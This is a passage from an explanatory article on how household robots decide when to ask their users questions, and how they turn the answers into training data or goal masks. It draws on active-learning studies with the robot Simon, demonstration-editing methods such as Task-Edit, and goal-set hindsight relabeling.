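The simplest way to decide whether a question is worth asking is to compare the time it takes to answer with the time it would save on average. Say the woman needs ten seconds to answer, and a minute to swap a mug she doesn't want. If the robot puts out the green mug without asking, she loses an average of 60 seconds times the probability that colour matters, so the robot should ask only if that probability is above one in six. For a mistake that takes ten minutes to clean up, such as spilled coffee, the threshold falls to one in sixty. The threshold is lower still when the answer will stay useful for years. It also falls because a person may put up with the wrong mug instead of swapping it, in which case the robot doesn't learn that it made a mistake.

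Answering a robot's questions can take effort as well as time. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used pairs of coloured paper shapes to teach Simon, the robot from the cereal-pouring study, concepts such as "house". Simon would ask the person to replace one piece, for example "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?", and the person could then say whether the result was still a house. This is close to a variant query, except that the experimenters had defined the house and the person had to build the altered version.

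Simon never asked questions in one condition and asked after every example in another. In a third, it asked only when the person's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples were left. In the fourth, it waited until the person said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. People did better in all three conditions with questions, with no significant difference between them. They felt least in control when Simon asked every time, and some complained of being bombarded. Asked to choose between inviting the questions themselves and letting Simon decide when to ask, two thirds preferred to invite them. The rest preferred Simon to decide, since this took less effort. It is hard to separate the effects of the conditions completely from those of order and concept, because the condition without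 questions always came first and each condition had its own concept to teach.

People also noticed when a question was pointless. Simon could ask for only one piece to change at a time, so it sometimes had to request an arrangement it already understood to reach a useful one. In the condition where Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions that people ignored were of this type. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that pointless questions may have made people less willing to answer the useful ones.

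Simon's questions did not save any time, because people kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept. They underestimated what it knew in the conditions with questions, but when it never asked, they overestimated its knowledge and stopped too early. A robot should therefore tell its teacher when it has finished asking questions.

An earlier pilot shows why it is not enough for a robot to just stop asking questions. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), the robot Simon asked by pointing at a piece, looking towards its replacement and lighting up its ears in the right colour. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures did not recognise them as questions. One of the two who did followed every request and taught all four concepts perfectly. But when Simon stopped asking, he was "skeptical" and began testing it, and about 12% of the examples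 he gave taught it nothing new. Both people who understood the questions wanted more say in the teaching, while the two whose robot never asked wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand. Only nine people took part, so these are observations rather than results.

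## What does the robot do with the answers?

Suppose the woman has accepted the breakfast table with a green mug, and the robot has recorded that colour is irrelevant. If the robot's policy knocks over green mugs, this record alone won't fix it, and the program that decides when the table is finished may still require a red one. The robot can use her answer to make training data, so that its policy learns to handle mugs of any colour. It can also use the answer to change the goal, so that a table with a mug of any colour counts as finished.

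### One demonstration, many mugs

Peng and colleagues make training data from the demonstration that the owner gave after the robot failed. It is a series of images, each paired with her action at that moment. If she says that the feature behind the failure is irrelevant, the scene editor goes through all the feature's possible values. For each value, it changes the feature in every image and keeps her actions as they were:

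(s̃₀, a₀ʰ), (s̃₁, a₁ʰ), … , (s̃ₜ, aₜʰ)

where s̃ₜ is an edited image and aₜʰ is the action she took at that step. The policy then trains on the original and all the copies until it produces her action for each image. The same action goes with every colour, so colour is no help in predicting the action, and the policy learns to ignore it. If the robot still fails, the owner demonstrates again and the cycle repeats.

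If she says the feature matters, the editor makes no copies and the policy trains on her single demonstration. The same happens if the search found no edit that repaired the failure.

In VIMA, the simulated world with the robot arm, objects come in 81 colours, so if an object's colour is irrelevant, one demonstration can become 81. (Most of these "colours" are patterns. *Wonderful Team* (2024), which tests a robot planner in the same simulator, counts 17 plain colours and 65 image textures, one more in total than Peng and colleagues.) If the object's shape is irrelevant too, there are 29 × 81 = 2,349 versions of it. If the colour and shape of the object it has to be placed on are also irrelevant, there are about 5.5 million combinations. A program that varied everything to be safe would have to train on a large sample of these, and most of the copies would not help fix the failure.

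The copies keep the demonstrated actions, so a feature can be safely changed only if it affects neither the goal nor the movement. Suppose the owner demonstrates with a glass mug, gripping it gently, and says truthfully that the material doesn't matter to her. The copies then teach the robot to lift a heavy ceramic mug with the same gentle grip. In most of the tasks in *VIMA* (2022), the arm has a suction cup and can lift many shapes with much the same movement, so shape is less of a problem there than in a kitchen, where a hand with fingers needs a different grip for a bowl than for a mug.

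### What the fine-tuning test measured

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to vary in the copies.

| Condition | Feature that the program varied |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | random features |
| Unaided people | the right one as often as participants named it after seeing only the failure, otherwise random |
| People shown the repaired run | the right one as often as participants named it after seeing both videos, otherwise random |
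| Perfect answers | always the right one |

The researchers tested each policy on ten tasks that matched what the user wanted, and found that more accurate feedback led to more efficient learning. *A faster way to teach a robot*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, adds that the team still hoped to try the method on real robots.

For the two human conditions, the researchers measured how often people named the right feature in each simulated world, and the program varied the right feature at that rate instead of using any participant's answers directly. The results for people are therefore roughly a mixture of the results for perfect answers and for random ones. Suppose that varying the right feature gives 90% success and varying random features gives 40%. People would then average 65% if they were right half the time and 80% if they were right 80%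 of the time. Participants had already proved better at naming the cause after the second video, so the condition based on that video should come out ahead whenever varying the right feature beats varying a random one. The test adds evidence that varying the right feature does work better.

The test also covered only failures in which the changed feature was irrelevant. When the feature was relevant, participants wrongly accepted the change about 21% of the time. In a home, each of those answers would trigger the copying. Someone who wants the robot to go to the blue object, but mistakenly accepts a red one, would train it to go to an object of any colour. Peng and colleagues did not measure how a policy behaves after such a mistake.

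### Changing more than colour

If the woman says that the mug may stand anywhere, the robot can't just edit the images, because reaching a mug in a new place takes a different movement. Recent systems edit the movement as well. *Task Editing for Generalizable 3D Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Edit, which rebuilds a single demonstration in a simulator and changes it there.

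The system makes a 3D model of each object from four pictures and tracks how the objects moved during the demonstration. It then splits the robot's movement into stretches where the hand travels and stretches where it handles an object. When an object's position or angle changes, the system adjusts the handling motion to match and fills in a smooth path between one stretch of handling and the next. For an object with a new shape, it finds the matching part, such as the rim of a different cup, and shifts the handling motion there. A person has to mark the matching parts by hand when the shapes differ a lot, as an apple and a corn cob do.

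Task-Edit can also change the order of steps, repeat a step such as shaking a drink box, replace the background and add unrelated objects. It leaves a 4 cm gap between the new objects and everything already on the table. If it adds an obstacle, it can make the arm lift over the obstacle. A policy trained without such examples almost always failed to avoid obstacles, while one trained on them succeeded 92% of the time.

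In nine tasks on real robots, policies trained on Task-Edit's data succeeded 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 71.9% for policies trained on 50 human demonstrations per task. In three tasks with objects and combinations that were not in the training data, success rose from 59.1% with 60 generated demonstrations to 81.8% with 240. Producing 300 demonstrations of a cooking task with Task-Edit took people about 15 minutes of work, instead of the 25 hours needed to record them all.

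No user tells Task-Edit which changes are harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decides which steps depend on which others, and the system may reorder the rest. In the resulting demonstration, the robot could stir the vegetables before it pours the sauce, although a particular cook may insist on the opposite order. A picture of the finished dish wouldn't show which step came first, so the robot would have to show her the steps or ask in words.

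Task-Edit also works mainly with rigid objects and handles towels and drawers poorly. On the breakfast table, it could vary the mug and the spoon, but probably not the cloth.

### Writing the answers into the goal

The other use of her answers leaves the policy alone and changes what it aims for. It relies on the goal-set rule from the first section. Vélez García and colleagues call their method Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling. Their robot takes as inputs a reference state *g*, such as the shown goal, and the ones and zeros of *q*, which act as a mask over it. With the tolerance written out, the robot has reached its goal when

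(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where *s* is the current state, *n* is the number of entries marked 1, and ε is the tolerance.

Because the formula averages the error, marking more features as relevant can make the robot less careful about each of them if ε stays fixed. Suppose ε is 1 cm². If only one position counts, the robot may miss it by 1 cm. If four positions count and three are exact, it may miss the fourth by 2 cm. The formula allows a different ε for each mask, but in one experiment Vélez García and colleagues instead tested each group of entries separately and required every group to pass. A robot that fills in the mask from a person's answers should also use separate tests.

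The robot learns from recordings in which nobody stated a goal. *Hindsight relabeling* takes a state that the robot reached later in a recording and treats it as the goal it had been pursuing. Normally the robot must match that whole state. But if a recording ends with a cube in the left corner and the arm raised, it is also an example of how to get the cube into the corner, whatever the arm does. Each training step uses this fact as follows:

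1. The program takes one moment from a recording, with its state, the robot's action and the next state.
2. It picks a reference state. To train the policy, it uses a later state from the same recording. To train the part that estimates how far away the goal is, it also uses the current state (20% of the time) and random states from the whole dataset (30%).
3. It draws a random mask. It marks every entry as relevant in 15% of masks, scattered entries in another 15%, and one to four runs of neighbouring entries in the rest.
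4. It replaces the irrelevant entries of both states with placeholders, adds the mask, and uses the success test to label the step.
5. The learning algorithm updates itself in its usual way.

The policy also receives the complete current state, so the robot can still see a spoon whose position is irrelevant to the goal and steer around it.

On the cube-moving and similar tasks in OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, robots that trained only for the correct mask succeeded 60.6% of the time on average. Robots that trained with random masks averaged 55.0%, as noted in the first section, so being able to change goals later lowered success by about six percentage points. Training with masks made from named parts, such as the cube's position, also averaged about 55%, so the method does not need a list of meaningful features during training. The benefit of random masks depended on the task and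 the learning algorithm. When a simulated walking robot had to cross a maze, training with random masks instead of on the whole state lowered success from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another.

Vélez García and colleagues then gave one trained robot seven different goals, changing only the reference state and the mask.

| What had to match | Trained to match everything | Trained with random masks |
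|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube's direction | 58% | 57% |
| Cube's position and direction | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Hand's position | 78% | 98% |
| Hand's position and direction | 72% | 99% |
| Hand's position, direction and opening | 59% | 85% |

The robot does worst on the goal most like the woman's mug, if she cares about both where the mug sits and which way its handle points. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may have contained too few useful examples, or that training on many masks at once may have caused interference. So a correct mask doesn't guarantee that the robot can reach the goal. The tests also counted a goal as reached if the robot met it at any moment, even if the cube moved away afterwards, but the breakfast table has to stay ready.

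### From answers to a mask

In these experiments, the researchers, not users, wrote the masks to fit each goal. They point out that a user could change the mask later without retraining the robot. Variant queries are one way to do that.

The robot can start with every feature marked 1. For the mug's colour, place and handle, the spoon's place, and the cloth's colour and place, the mask is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The woman accepts a table with a green mug and a moved spoon, so the mask becomes (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). She refuses a table with the mug on the right, so the mug's place stays at 1. She accepts a handle that points left, which changes the mask to (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), and then she leaves for work. The robot never asked about the cloth, so the cloth must still match the photograph.

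The robot must also know which numbers belong to each feature. In Vélez García and colleagues' work, the state for a single cube has 28 numbers and lists the cube's direction twice, once as four numbers and once as two. If the robot cleared only the two-number version, it would still try to match the direction. The state does not include colour. For a robot that works from camera images, Vélez García and colleagues say the entries would have to be learned features, parts of objects or descriptions in words.

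Robots can already get a different kind of mask from words. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025), a program finds the object named in a text and marks its pixels in the camera image. This mask shows the robot which object to handle, but not which of the object's features matter.

### What a wrong answer costs

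If the robot wrongly treats colour as relevant, it becomes too restrictive. If it uses a mask, it waits for the red mug even though three other clean mugs are in the cupboard. If it uses the answers to generate training data, it makes no copies of the demonstration with other colours, so the policy learns from a single demonstration with a green mug and may fail again when the mug is yellow. The woman then has to demonstrate the task again, which is tiresome, but she can see that something is wrong.

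The opposite mistake, training on all 81 colours when colour does matter, is harder to notice because the robot will handle every mug smoothly, including 79 colours that the user has neither shown it nor judged. Even a correct answer about green may not apply to orange. Peng and colleagues' method starts again only when the user reports a failure, and it may then be unable to find the cause. Suppose a green and a red mug stand side by side, the robot takes the green one, and she demonstrates taking the red one. The policy now ignores colour, so changing a mug's colour will not change what the robot does. The search might instead find that removing the green mug corrects the behaviour, and the robot would then ask her about that mug's presence.

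Reversing the training is also difficult. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies a robot that three users correct in turn, with a short round of training after each session. A quarter of each training batch comes from earlier sessions, so an old mistake would keep returning. Deleting one user's corrections and training on the rest does not produce the robot that would have existed without that user, because the others would have watched a different robot, stepped in at different moments and given different corrections. To get that robot for comparison, the study reruns the whole history without the user, which is possible only because its users are scripts.

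With a mask, the robot changes a 0 back to a 1, and the next morning it looks for a red mug. But it has to allow for the possibility that it was wrong, which the language-model filter that Merker and colleagues used did not do. The robot can also reduce the effect of a mistake by trying the strictest mask first and using her permissions only when it can't match the photograph. She then gets a green mug only on mornings when the red one is dirty.

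How sure the robot should be depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose she loses one minute if the policy is needlessly fussy about colour, and ten, including retraining time, if it wrongly ignores colour. The robot should then make the copies only if the chance that colour matters is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. By the earlier calculation, which starts from even odds and uses the participants' error rate, one acceptance leaves a 21% chance that colour matters and two independent acceptances leave about 7%, so the robot needs two. If the same mistake in a mask wastes only two minutes, the threshold is 1 in 3, and one acceptance is enough. The robot could change the mask after her first yes and make the training copies after her second. But if its policy can't handle a green mug at all, the new mask won't help until the policy has trained on the copies.
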